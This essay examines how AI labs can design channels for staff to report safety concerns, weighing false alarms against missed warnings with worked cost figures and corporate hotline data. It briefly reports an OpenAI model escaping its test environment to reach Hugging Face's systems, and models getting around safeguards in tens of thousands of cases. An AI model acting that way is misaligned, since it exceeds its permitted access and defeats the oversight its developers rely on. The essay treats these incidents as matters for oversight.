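# Designing channels for AI lab employees to report safety concerns: balancing false alarms against missed warnings

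## What a safety disclosure channel is for and how it can fail

A disclosure channel is a set procedure for employees to report a safety concern and have it reviewed, either inside the company or by a public authority. Companies that develop advanced AI need these channels because their staff often see dangers before outsiders can. Banks and government contractors have had them for decades, but AI developers adopted them late. According to Transformer's article *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, OpenAI was the first major AI developer to publish its whistleblowing policy, and it did so only in October 2024.

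Suppose a researcher at an AI lab reads the logs of a dangerous-capability test, which checks whether a new model could, for example, help an amateur make a biological weapon. The model scored low, but she thinks the testers gave it too few attempts and none of the tools a determined user would have, so the low score may only reflect a weak test. She raises this in a meeting, where people nod but don't change the release date.

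Her manager is the quickest recipient and often the best, because a manager can order a second run. But the manager is probably responsible for meeting the same release date. The compliance team can open a formal investigation, secure the logs and question the testers. But it may have nobody who can tell a weak test from a sound one, and it may be close to the people whose job is to defend the company. OpenAI's channels ran through its legal team, and Transformer described this as a major conflict of interest because the same team would have to respond on the company's behalf.

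A hotline, usually a telephone number or a web form, lets her report without giving her name. That protects her less than it seems if only five people have read the logs, and a flaw in a test is hard to explain in a single anonymous message. Some hotlines therefore offer two-way anonymous reporting, which lets investigators question a reporter whose identity they cannot see. The board of directors has the most power in the company and can overrule the chief executive and hold the release. But it meets only occasionally and hears about technical matters mostly from the managers whose decision she disputes.

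Outside the company, a regulator can demand documents and impose penalties if a law covers the matter. The European Union has opened a secure reporting tool for people with concerns about AI companies. A journalist can publish what an employee knows, which may embarrass the company into a delay, but cannot make anyone hand over the logs. The employee may also breach her confidentiality agreement by talking. She can resign, which may bring attention, but she then loses access to the evidence, and her resignation doesn't oblige anyone to rerun any tests.

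Whistleblowers seem to turn to the press late. A journalist who has worked extensively with them writes in Transformer that they usually raise a concern informally, often more than once, and that almost all of them then tried an official channel and failed before they approached the media or legislators. This observation is skewed, since people whose company fixed the problem have no reason to contact a reporter. Still, it suggests that many public disclosures began as unsuccessful internal reports.

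### False alarms and misses

A miss is a serious problem that the channel fails to catch, because nobody reported it, because reviewers dismissed the report or because the company did not act on it. A false alarm is a report that takes up review time although there is no serious problem behind it. In the researcher's case the possibilities look like this:

| | Reviewers investigate and follow the report through | Nobody reports, or the report goes nowhere |
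|---|---|---|
| The test was too weak to reveal a danger | Caught: the company repeats the test before release | Miss: the model goes out on the strength of a worthless result |
| The test was sound | False alarm: investigators spend days confirming it | No report, no cost; a report that reviewers dismiss at once is a cheap false alarm |

The rows depend on whether the test was sound, not on what anyone later does with the model. Suppose that releasing a model after a worthless test carries a one-in-twenty chance of serious harm. A company that ignored twenty correct warnings about such tests and released the models would suffer one disaster on average. If it graded the reports by what happened afterwards, it would count the other nineteen as false alarms and conclude that its safety staff habitually raise alarms without cause.

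False alarms are also much easier to see than missed warnings. Each one leaves a file, some hours on an investigator's timesheet and an annoyed product team. A missed warning usually leaves no trace until the harm occurs, and may leave none even then if the employee never came forward. Managers who look only at their own records will tend to think they get too many reports and miss hardly any warnings.

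A company also cannot accept unlimited false alarms in order to catch every real problem. Its review capacity, the hours qualified staff have to examine reports in a given period, is limited, and most of the people qualified to judge a capability test are those who build and test models. Triage, a short first review to decide which reports to investigate, how soon and by whom, helps staff use those hours well. If there are still more reports than staff can review, real warnings are delayed behind false alarms, and some are missed as a result.

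If the testers had run a second, stronger series of trials to which the researcher had no access, her report would be a false alarm, but an honest one. A colleague who invents a flaw to stop a rival's project also produces a false alarm, and it can take just as much time to investigate. The colleague should be punished, to deter fabrication. Punishing the researcher would deter people with real warnings too, since hardly anyone can be certain of being right when they report. The legal standard of reasonable belief protects a mistaken reporter if a person with the same information could have believed the report. The main AI whistleblower bills before the US Congress in August 2026 adopted that standard, as Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) noted in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, an article in favour of stronger protection.

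### How a safety report differs from a fraud report

Most of the data on disclosure channels concerns fraud and ordinary misconduct. For example, an accountant might find that his firm has booked next year's sales as this year's. If he is right, the firm has already broken a rule, and an outside auditor who has never met him can check this against the dates on the invoices.

A researcher who reports a safety risk may not be able to point to a law that was broken. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Sayidali and colleagues imagine an employee who had spotted the risk beforehand and told a government body. They find it unclear whether current US law would have protected that person. The US has no single federal whistleblower law, and protections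 for private-sector workers mostly cover particular kinds of wrongdoing. Most state laws cover only reports of legal violations. California's SB 53, which was written for advanced AI, protects safety disclosures only when the risk meets a catastrophic threshold.

Her report also concerns something that may never happen. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, acknowledged that experts disagree on the probability of severe harms from AI. Even people who work on the technology give very different estimates. In a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers, the typical respondent put a 5 percent chance on AI causing human extinction or something similarly severe. Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on making AI systems act as people intend, puts the chance of extinction alone above 10 percent within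 the next decade. Nolan (2026) reported both figures in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*.

Those are estimates about the whole field, but the same disagreement arises over individual tests. Two reviewers can read the same logs, agree on every fact in them and still disagree about whether to delay the release. Fraud investigators can often settle a disagreement by finding a document, but here there may be no such document. Whether a report counts as a false alarm or a caught problem therefore depends partly on who reviews it. One reviewer may dismiss a report that another would have upheld, even though both are acting in good faith.

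A channel also needs people who can judge the reports. Bommasani and colleagues describe systemic opacity in key areas of the AI industry and list whistleblower protections among the main instruments for reducing it. But the opacity that makes an insider's warning valuable also makes it hard to check. An investigator at a public authority would need the test protocol, access to the model and somebody able to run the trial again. The researcher's own colleagues could judge the report fastest, but many of them want the release to go ahead. A designer will struggle to find many reviewers who are both independent and familiar with the system.

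Some safety reports are close to fraud reports, such as a report that a company did not test a model as thoroughly as it told investors. Transformer points out that US protections for people who report financial irregularities might cover AI workers who can frame their concerns in those terms. An outsider could confirm a claim that the company skipped a promised test or misstated its result, so the experience from finance should carry over fairly well to reports like these.

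### From the exit agreements to the resignations of 2026

Sayidali and colleagues trace two financial laws to disasters, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act to the collapse of the energy company Enron and the Dodd-Frank Act to the 2008 financial crisis. In AI, the question of whether employees can raise concerns came up through employment contracts instead. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, refused to sign an agreement that would have barred him for life from disparaging the company. His refusal risked nearly $2 million in equity he had already earned. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Agreements like this produce the least visible kind of missed warning, because the warning never reaches a reviewer.

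In June 2024 Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower laws were of little use because the risks they feared were not yet illegal. Their requests to the companies included an anonymous process for staff to raise such concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body. A month later, insiders objected that OpenAI's non-disclosure agreements appeared to require staff to get permission before going to a regulator. OpenAI said it had never tried to bar such disclosures, and it published its whistleblowing policy that October.

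Two years later, employees were giving warnings by resigning. On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, announced on X that he was leaving the industry. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he called their safety work inadequate given the pressure around it, though not fake, and argued that private companies should not be making this decision alone.

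Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, and neither company immediately answered a request for comment, according to the Associated Press' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Hubinger, who works at Anthropic, responded that Coxon was correct and that the company was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for keeping a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, aligned with human intentions. *I Agree With Jacob* (2026), by the blogger paddo, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as replying, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him". ABC News' *Former Anthropic, OpenAI employee sounds alarm over AI development pace* (2026) reports that four days after the resignation, Amodei published a letter calling for slower development across the industry, and that Coxon welcomed it as "a substantial step".

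David Robinson left OpenAI a few weeks later, after three and a half years there in which he wrote the safety reports for 12 launches (The News International, *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, 2026). In an essay for *The Atlantic* on 3 October, he argued that a company rushing from one launch to the next could not take the care that the technology needed. He said AI companies should learn from nuclear power plants, where layers of backup and slow planning keep one person's mistake from becoming a disaster (Constantin, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, 2026). He also said that the culture at OpenAI was broken (Simon, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, 2026). The company replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving the live monitoring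 of its models. Within a week it was also defending its dismissal of three safety researchers (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

Neither resignation proves that a disclosure channel failed. Coxon's posts centred on the companies' strategy, and senior colleagues accepted much of his account, so an investigator would have had little to establish. He disputed the decision to go on building, which no compliance team can settle. If a company invites such complaints without saying who will answer them, it will collect reports that no reviewer can close. Robinson's complaint is closer to what a channel can handle, because haste leaves evidence. If testers cut a trial short or nobody reads a log, one employee can report it and another can check.

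Little is known about how well AI companies handle such reports. Karl Koch, founder of the AI Whistleblowing Initiative, which campaigns for better channels, wants the companies to publish figures on how often staff use them and what comes of it. OpenAI had made no such commitment when Transformer wrote about its policy. Designers therefore have to use numbers from other kinds of reporting. Company hotlines for general misconduct provide data on how many reports arrive and how many investigators confirm. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) runs a programme that takes tips from the public and pays for those that lead to large penalties. The False Claims Act, a US law, lets a private person sue anyone who has defrauded the government, on the government's behalf, and keep a share of the money recovered. This evidence comes mainly from cases of broken rules and lost money, so it applies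 more directly to a skipped test or a misstated result than to a dispute about how dangerous a model is.

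## Working out how many false alarms to accept

A channel that catches real warnings will also collect false alarms, and its designer has to decide how many to accept. The simplest starting point is a single report and a team with plenty of time. The answer changes considerably when staff time is limited.

### When one report is worth investigating

Let p be the probability that the reported problem is real, L the loss to expect if it is, e the share of that loss that acting now would avert, and c the cost of investigating. The company should investigate when

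p × L × e > c

The left side is the loss that the company can expect to avoid by taking the report seriously.

Suppose again that releasing a model after a worthless test carries a one-in-twenty chance of serious harm, and that a researcher reports that the dangerous-capability test was too weak. If the harm would cost $1 billion, L is $50 million. If a proper test would lead to fixes that avert half of the loss, e is 0.5. The reviewers think she is almost certainly wrong and put p at 1%. The expected saving from investigating is still 0.01 × $50 million × 0.5, or $250,000. Three people would spend a total of 240 hours on her report over two weeks, which at $500 an hour costs $120,000. The company should let them investigate, even though 99 times out of 100 they will find that the test was fine. On these invented figures, the investigation breaks even when p is about 0.5%.

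A two-hour first look costs only $1,000 at the same rate, and it pays for itself if the chance that the problem is real is above 1 in 25,000. A company therefore has little reason to discourage reports as long as someone has time for that first look. Under OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), staff who are unsure whether something amounts to misconduct should report it anyway. A company can accept such uncertain reports and still require much stronger evidence before it starts a full investigation.

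The timing of a report also matters. Suppose the researcher files hers a week before the launch, and waiting for the result of the investigation would mean postponing the launch for two weeks, at a cost of $10 million. Postponing would then be worth the cost only if p is above about 40%. The company could investigate while the launch went ahead, but e would be lower because some of the harm could happen before the result came in. The same report would have been cheaper to check and more useful a month earlier, which is a good reason to welcome early and half-formed concerns.

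Doctors face a similar choice between treating a patient, running more tests and leaving the patient alone. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) derives two threshold probabilities for making this choice. If the probability of disease is below the lower threshold, the doctor should neither test nor treat. If it is above the upper threshold, she should treat at once, and if it is between the two, she should test first. For an AI company, stopping the launch is the equivalent of treatment, and most reports worth any attention will fall in the middle range.

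### When the possible loss is enormous and disputed

The rule stops being useful when L is enormous. Suppose a report concerns a flaw that could cause human extinction, and somebody values eight billion lives at $10 million each. L is then $80 quadrillion. With the same e and c as before, the company should investigate at any p above about three in a trillion. Nobody can tell a probability of three in a trillion from one in a million. Almost any report that mentions extinction would qualify, however implausible, so the rule wouldn't help reviewers choose between them.

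Experts' disagreement about severe harms from AI also affects L. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) found that some insiders think researchers can work out how to control the most advanced models, while others want companies to stop training new ones. Several employees felt that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. By contrast, *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* (Karanam) describes a University College London survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, which suggests that most are not worried about an existential threat.

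Whoever estimates the harm, L, therefore largely decides whether a concern is investigated. A reporter who knows the rule can get almost any concern investigated by describing it as a step towards catastrophe, and an executive who wants a launch to go smoothly can get the same concern dismissed by calling the harm small.

A designer can define a few severity classes in advance and assign the same severity, L, to every report in a class. Reviewers can then leave L out when comparing reports within a class and rank them by p × e ÷ c, where p is how likely the problem is, e is how much acting would help, and c is the effort needed to check the report. Two experts can agree on that ranking even if their estimates of L differ by a factor of a million. They will still disagree about how much staff time the whole class deserves, but the company's leadership or board should decide that rather than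 individual reviewers.

### When there are more reports than hours

The rule also treats each report as if it were the only one. In an example with invented figures, a company receives 200 reports a year, and four of them concern serious problems, a base rate of 2%. Triage takes 2 hours per report, an investigation takes 60, and qualified staff have 2,000 hours a year for both.

At triage, reviewers send 90% of the serious reports (the sensitivity) and 10% of the others (the false-positive rate) for investigation. That comes to 3.6 serious reports and 19.6 false alarms a year, or about 23 investigations. Triage and investigations together take 1,792 hours. Precision, the share of investigated reports that concern a serious problem, is about 16%. On average, reviewers miss 0.4 serious reports a year, or two every five years. This channel is working well even though about five out of six investigations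 find nothing serious.

The team could also receive 200 unfounded reports, for example because staff have begun to report everything to protect themselves. Each one takes 2 hours to triage and has a one-in-ten chance of leading to a 60-hour investigation, so it takes 8 hours on average. The team had 208 hours to spare, enough for only 26 of these reports. With all 200, meeting the same standard takes 3,392 hours in total.

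If the reviewers keep that standard and take reports in the order they arrive, they have time for 20 of the 43 investigations. They will miss 2.3 of the 4 serious reports on average, mostly because those reports are still waiting in the queue. A stricter standard that passes on 70% of serious reports and 3% of the rest fits into 1,681 hours and misses 1.2 serious reports on average. The stricter standard is therefore better than letting a queue form, although the company still misses three times as many serious reports as it did in the quieter year. Precision rises from 16% to 19%, so a manager who judged the channel by precision alone would think it had improved.

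When investigators are busy, c also has to include the value of the investigation they would otherwise have done, on top of the $30,000 for 60 hours of work. In the overloaded year, only 8% of the reports passed on under the old standard are serious. If catching a serious problem averts $25 million, as in the researcher's case, the average investigation is worth about $2 million. Investigating a report with a 1% chance of being right is worth $250,000, so it has to wait, although a team with spare time should spend weeks on it.

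Real volumes may be far larger. In September, Mills (2026) reported in *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of cases in which models had taken problematic steps, such as getting around a safeguard. Most were not known to have caused real-world harm. Companies run hundreds of thousands of tests or more, so even a rare behaviour can produce thousands of cases. Triaging 20,000 cases at 2 hours each would take 40,000 hours, twenty times the hours the illustrative team has.

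These are records of what models did, and few of them began as an employee's report. But employees can now report such cases too. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* sets out a procedure for this. According to Fried and Sabin's *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (2026), any employee may flag a suspected case, and the company promises to publish the simplest ones within 6 business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases take longer. If staff are overloaded, they will either miss deadlines like these or examine each case less carefully. Grouping cases that have the same cause and examining a few from each group would reduce the work.

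### Choosing the bar with signal detection theory

A stricter standard loses real warnings because serious reports and baseless ones can look alike. Signal detection theory is the usual way to analyse such decisions. *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* gives the example of someone who looks out of the window each morning and decides whether to cycle to work or drive. The morning sky doesn't reliably show whether the day will be wet, so a cyclist who drives at the first sign of cloud will get soaked less often but will also drive on more dry days.

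Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, trace the theory to work on electronic signals in the 1950s and apply it to diagnosis. They separate accuracy, which is how well the evidence distinguishes the two kinds of case, from the threshold, which is how much evidence a person demands before saying yes. If accuracy stays the same, lowering the threshold raises both sensitivity and the false-positive rate. In their illustration, a radiologist who follows up any woman with at least a 5% chance of breast cancer finds 80 of every 100 cancers and wrongly alarms 20 of every 100 healthy women. If she lowers the threshold to 2%, she finds 95 but wrongly alarms 50. Similarly, the reviewers in the company example are about equally accurate under both triage standards but demand more evidence under the stricter one.

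Swets and colleagues also give a formula for the best threshold, which they credit to Peterson, Birdsall and Fox (1954). For a disclosure channel it comes to

S = (baseless reports ÷ serious reports) × (cost of a needless investigation ÷ net gain from catching a serious problem)

Here S is a ratio of likelihoods. Reviewers should forward a report if its contents are at least S times as likely when there is a serious problem as when the situation is harmless. The formula is algebraically the same as the investigation rule, but p in the rule is the reviewer's estimate after reading the report, while the formula starts from the mix of reports before anyone has read them.

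The quieter year has 196 baseless reports and 4 serious ones. With a needless investigation costing $30,000 and catching a serious problem worth about $25 million, S is about 0.06. According to Swets and colleagues, thresholds used in practice run from about 5 (strict) to about 0.2 (lenient). At 0.06, reviewers would send nearly every report on for investigation, and triaging and investigating all 200 would take 12,400 hours.

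So when a missed problem would be very harmful, staff time runs out long before reviewers reach the threshold that costs and benefits would justify. The company can then use a simpler goal, which Swets and colleagues also describe: set the highest tolerable false-positive rate and catch as many real cases as possible within it. A company can work out the tolerable rate from its staff hours. In the overloaded year, 1,200 hours remain after triage, enough for 20 investigations, so reviewers should send on the 20 most promising of the 400 reports, or about 5%.

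### From noticing a danger to acting on it

Triage is only one of the places where a company can lose a warning. Somebody has to notice the problem and report it. Then reviewers have to pass the report on, investigators have to confirm it and managers have to act. The share of serious problems that the company deals with is a product:

noticed × reported × passed on × confirmed × acted on

Each factor is the share of problems reaching a step that get past it. Suppose staff notice 70% of serious problems and report 40% of those. Reviewers forward 90% of the reports to investigators, who confirm 80% of them, and managers act on 75% of the confirmed problems. Multiplying these shares shows that the company deals with about 15 of every 100 serious problems.

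If staff reported 60% of the problems they notice, the company would deal with 23 of them, or 50% more. Raising triage sensitivity from 90% to 95% instead would bring the figure to 16, about 6% more, and even perfect triage would bring it only to 17. These percentage gains don't depend on the other factors.

More reporting also brings more false alarms, so it helps only if reviewers still pass on more serious reports despite the extra work. If the 4 serious reports in the quieter year are 40% of what staff noticed, staff noticed 10 serious problems and kept quiet about 6. At a 60% reporting rate, 6 serious reports would come in. Suppose the extra volume forces the reviewers to adopt the stricter standard, with 70% sensitivity. They would still pass on 4.2 serious reports, compared with 3.6 before. Reviewers can apply the stricter standard within 2,000 hours until the total reaches about 460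 reports a year. The company could therefore take in about 260 extra reports, only 2 of them serious, and still catch more serious problems than before. If none of the extra reports were serious, it would catch fewer. A designer therefore wants a change that brings forward people who have been keeping quiet about real problems.

The 40% figure assumes that each problem has one witness. If three people notice a problem and each independently has a 40% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one reports it is 78%. People on the same team are not very independent, though, because they answer to the same manager and each may assume that another has already said something.

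There is some evidence about where AI companies lose warnings, but it doesn't supply rates to put into the product. In the Hugging Face incident, the loss came at the beginning. *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that OpenAI was unaware its agents had attacked the platform until Hugging Face told it several weeks later. A perfect hotline would not have helped if no employee had noticed anything.

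There are also signs that staff keep quiet about problems they notice. Mousicos (2026), in *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings*, describes a survey by Movchan Agency in which 82% of AI workers said they had stayed silent in an internal meeting about a safety, capability or accuracy concern because speaking felt professionally risky. More than half said this had happened more than once. Asked why, 42% mentioned fear of being blacklisted in the industry and 40% fear of losing equity. An agency's own survey is weak evidence, and this one doesn't measure the share of problems that go unreported. Someone who kept quiet once may have spoken up other times or gone to a manager afterwards, and a concern about accuracy may be trivial. Still, if the survey is roughly right, companies probably lose far more warnings to silence than to careless triage.

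Warnings can also stall after they reach leadership. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* relays a Reuters report that OpenAI's leadership had known for weeks about an incident involving a German wiki filled by AI agents, and had said nothing. The leadership may have been fixing the fault in private, so this is clearer evidence of slow disclosure than of a failure to act. Better triage would not have helped here either, because leadership already had the information.

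### Ways out of an overload

A company in the overloaded year, with 400 reports and 2,000 hours, has several options. The table assumes that staff take reports in order of arrival when they pass on more than they can investigate.

| Change | Hours needed | Serious reports missed, out of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 3,392 | 2.3 |
| Triage in 1 hour instead of 2, equally accurate | 2,992 | 1.8 |
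| Higher bar (70% sensitivity, 3% false positives) | 1,681 | 1.2 |
| Better report forms (90% sensitivity, 4% false positives) | 1,966 | 0.4 |
| More staff, to cover all the hours needed | 3,392 | 0.4 |

The team would be overloaded even if triage took no time, because the investigations alone need 2,592 hours. Faster triage helps more if the bar for investigating is also raised, because triage then makes up almost half of the work.

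The extra staff would have to supply 1,392 hours, which is less than one full-time job and costs $696,000 at the rate used above. The company would catch 0.8 additional serious reports a year compared with the higher bar, so the hire is worthwhile if dealing with one serious problem is worth more than $870,000. Even people who disagree greatly about the risk of extinction can probably agree that it is worth that much at a company building frontier models. The company will find it harder to recruit reviewers who are both qualified and independent than to fund them.

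Better forms make reviewers more accurate, so they can reject more baseless reports without losing real ones. A form might include questions about which test the concern involves, where the logs are and what result would show that the reporter is mistaken. In the table, forms cut the false-positive rate from 10% to 4%. This sounds optimistic, but Swets and colleagues describe a proportionally equal improvement in medicine. Six general radiologists read 118 mammograms in their usual way, then read them again months later with a checklist of features to rate and a computed probability of cancer for each case. At the same rate of detection, their false-positive rate fell from 20% to 8%. In a later study, the improvement was small over all 146 cases but much larger for the 56 most difficult, which is encouraging because safety reports are often difficult to judge.

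The comparison overstates the benefit of the forms, however. Specialists built the radiologists' checklist from 100 cases in which they already knew whether the patient had cancer, and an AI company is unlikely to have 100 old safety reports already known to be right or wrong. The radiologists also had the computed probability, which a form alone would not provide. A long form may also deter people from reporting. If it deterred more than about 22% of those with a serious problem to report, the company would catch fewer problems than if it simply raised the threshold.

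The higher bar requires no extra spending and takes effect immediately, so it makes sense as a stopgap while the company recruits and improves its forms. It is better to raise it at triage than to tell staff to report only when they are sure, because reviewers can revisit dismissed reports when they have more time, as long as those reports were filed.

### Deciding without a known base rate

Nobody knows the base rate for AI dangers, so a designer who uses these formulas to find the best threshold is only doing arithmetic on guesses. If one report in 5,000 were serious instead of one in 50, S would rise from 0.06 to about 6. Reviewers who had been forwarding nearly every report should then demand more evidence than people ask for in almost any field.

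But the base rate that matters for triage is the share of incoming reports with a serious problem behind them, and a company can learn that share much more easily than the probability of an AI catastrophe. If a report says a test was too weak, for example, testers can check by running a better one. The share of reports that investigators confirm at ordinary company hotlines gives a rough first estimate, though those reports mostly concern other kinds of misconduct. After a year or two, the company's own cases will give a better estimate, but it will still be skewed if investigators only examine the reports that triage passes on. Swets and colleagues describe the same problem in medicine, where pathologists mostly examine tissue from patients who already looked ill. A company has to re-examine some dismissed reports to find out how many were right.

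A designer can also make many decisions without knowing the base rate. Staffing depends mainly on the number of reports, which is easy to count. If only 1 of the 200 reports in the quieter year were serious, applying the original standard would take 1,648 hours, and if 12 were, it would take 2,176. Precision would rise from 4% to 36% between those two cases, so low precision doesn't prove that the reviewers are careless. Reviewers can rank reports and investigate as many as they have time for. Whatever the base rate, a company that gets staff to report 60% of the serious problems they notice instead of 40% will receive 50% more serious reports.

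How many reviewers to employ does depend on the base rate. If only 1 in 1,000 reports were serious, the extra hire in the overloaded year would catch one more serious problem about every twelve years. The hire would be justified only if dealing with that problem were worth more than about $8 million. On the figures used here, dealing with a useless test of a model's ability to help build weapons would be worth more than that, but dealing with many lesser lapses would not.

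## What company hotlines show about the quality of reports

Company hotlines provide real figures for some of the quantities invented in the examples above, such as how many reports arrive and how many of them investigators confirm. Few companies pay for these reports, so the figures also suggest what employees report without a bounty.

The largest collection of reports comes from NAVEX, which sells hotline and case-management software. Its *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026) covers 2.37 million reports received in 2025 by 4,052 organisations with about 77 million employees in total. The counts come from customers' case records. NAVEX's comments on them deserve more suspicion, because the company profits when hotlines look busy and useful. The benchmark also excludes organisations that received fewer than ten reports in the year.

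### What a typical hotline receives

The median organisation received a record 1.65 reports per 100 employees in 2025, up from 1.57 in each of the two previous years. A tenth of organisations received more than 13.6 reports per 100 employees, while another tenth received about 0.3 or fewer. Some of this variation comes from differences in what organisations count. The median was 1.06 for those that count only telephone and web reports, and 2.36 for those that also log emails and conversations with managers.

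At the median organisation, investigators wholly or partly confirmed 44% of the allegations on which they reached a finding, down from 46% the year before. The median time to close a case rose from 21 days to 28. Some of these times may be too short, because staff sometimes mark a case as closed when they pass it to another department that continues the investigation. Employees typically report an incident about eight days after it happens. On this timetable, the researcher who thinks a dangerous-capability test was too weak would get an answer about five weeks after the test, when the company may already have released the model.

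Slightly more than half of the reports at a typical organisation are anonymous. Investigators confirmed 34% of anonymous allegations and 50% of named ones. They can phone a named reporter with questions, but an anonymous reporter has to log back in to answer them, and at the median organisation only 31% ever did. Investigators may also be less inclined to believe someone they can't see. The confirmation rate was highest, at 60%, for reports made outside the web form and telephone line, mostly in person.

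The subject of the report matters at least as much. The table covers eight of NAVEX's 24 report types. The percentages are based on pooled reports from all organisations, and the last column gives the median time to close a report.

| Type of report | Share of all reports | Confirmed | Anonymous | Days to close |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace civility | 7.9% | 48% | 43% | 31 |
| Health and safety at work | 6.6% | 64% | 30% | 23 |
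| Discrimination | 5.6% | 32% | 40% | 32 |
| Data privacy | 5.3% | 74% | 8% | 26 |
| Accounting and auditing | 2.3% | 46% | 29% | 40 |
| Retaliation | 1.2% | 16% | 31% | 35 |
| Product quality and safety | 0.7% | 69% | 18% | 36 |
| Bribery and corruption | 0.5% | 40% | 41% | 68 |

Investigators confirm most reports about things that leave a trace. A data leak shows up in access logs, and an engineer can examine a faulty product. Retaliation is harder to confirm because an investigator has to establish why a manager moved someone to a worse job, and the manager will usually have another explanation. The 16% confirmation rate for retaliation reports is therefore poor evidence that employees imagine it.

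Part of the 16-point gap between named and anonymous reports may come from the kinds of problems people report anonymously rather than from anonymity itself. In the table, people who report privacy problems nearly always give their names, and investigators confirm about three quarters of these reports. Reports of discrimination are anonymous much more often and are much harder to prove. To find out how much anonymity hampers its own investigations, a company would need to compare named and anonymous reports of the same type.

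### How often tips uncover fraud

A high confirmation rate would be of little use if employees rarely reported anything important. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators, studies how known frauds were discovered. For its *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), investigators described 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories in which people defrauded their own employers. Tips led to the discovery of 43% of the cases, followed by internal audits at 15% and management reviews at 13%.

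Employees sent 55% of the tips, customers 21% and suppliers 11%. Employees' tips uncovered roughly a quarter of all the frauds in the sample. Hardly any of these tips depended on payment, since only 14% of the organisations offered whistleblowers rewards.

The sample has a large bias, however. ACFE asked each investigator for the largest case they had completed between January 2024 and September 2025, and accepted only cases with a reasonably certain culprit. The sample therefore leaves out undiscovered, unsolved and small frauds. If employees tend to notice stockroom theft but not a chief financial officer's false entries, the false entries are more likely to stay hidden and out of the sample, and tips will look more effective than they are.

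The survey also leaves out tips that led nowhere. ACFE's 43% is the share of discovered frauds that a tip uncovered, but a designer who wants to estimate false alarms needs the share of tips that concern a real fraud. The survey can't provide that share, because its results would be the same whether the roughly 1,000 frauds uncovered by tips came from 2,000 tips or 200,000.

ACFE also reports that frauds lasted a median of 11 months and cost $100,000 at organisations with a hotline or another formal way to report, compared with 17 months and $150,000 at organisations without one. Hotlines may well shorten frauds, but all 18 safeguards that ACFE compared in this way were associated with smaller losses and faster detection. Even a code of conduct, which can hardly detect fraud by itself, was among the four with the largest differences. Careful companies probably have most of the 18 safeguards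 at once, so the difference measured for each one also reflects how careful the company is overall.

### Whether more reports lead to fewer lawsuits

Accounting professors Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch studied whether companies with busier hotlines fare better afterwards. Their 2020 paper, *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, analysed nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 publicly traded US companies. The data came from NAVEX, which gave them limited access to anonymised reports from 2004 to 2017, as Welch explained in Security Magazine.

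Stubben and Welch measured how actively each company used its system in three ways, including the number of reports, and compared this with the company's later legal trouble. *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), their summary of an earlier version of the paper, linked an increase in use of one standard deviation (a measure of how widely companies differ) to 3.9% fewer pending lawsuits in the following year and 8.9% less money paid in settlements. Over three years the differences were 6.9% and 20.4%. The published version also links more reports to fewer government fines. Stubben and Welch found no sign that companies with more internal reports had more complaints to regulators.

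Companies with more reports tend to have fewer lawsuits, although one would expect misconduct to increase both. Stubben and Welch's explanation is that all companies have problems, and that reports let managers deal with them before anyone sues. If they are right, executives should usually be pleased when the number of reports rises, but many are not. In a 2018 article for NAVEX Global, the two researchers wrote that many leadership teams had a stated goal of zero reports, which a company can easily reach by not telling employees that the hotline exists.

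But the study doesn't establish that the reports prevented the lawsuits. Companies chose how much to promote their hotlines, and those that used them more were also older and more profitable. Internal Auditor's *Whistleblower Hotlines* quotes the finding that companies with weak governance, weak internal controls, rapid growth or signs of manipulated earnings used their systems less. A well-run company may both encourage reports and break fewer laws, and so would face fewer lawsuits even if nobody read the reports. The finding about rapid growth is a concern for AI developers, which are growing very fast.

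Reports can help only if somebody acts on them. *Internal whistleblowing systems without proper sanctions may backfire* (2023) describes a laboratory experiment in which punishment for misconduct was mild and hesitant, which is usual in practice according to the abstract. As the title indicates, a reporting system may do harm under those conditions. According to the abstract, it can also give a false impression that a company is following the rules. In NAVEX's data, organisations took no action on 13.7% of confirmed reports, and on 22.4% of confirmed reports about the environment, health and safety. Both rates are lower than the one in four assumed in the earlier example of how warnings get lost, although a training course counts as action in this data.

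For an AI company, the most useful lesson from this research is probably that a rising number of reports is not a sign that safety is getting worse. Managers who treat it as one will teach their staff to keep quiet. The research gives much less reason to expect a busy hotline to prevent rare disasters, which, unlike ordinary lawsuits and fines, don't happen often enough to count every year.

### What "unsubstantiated" means

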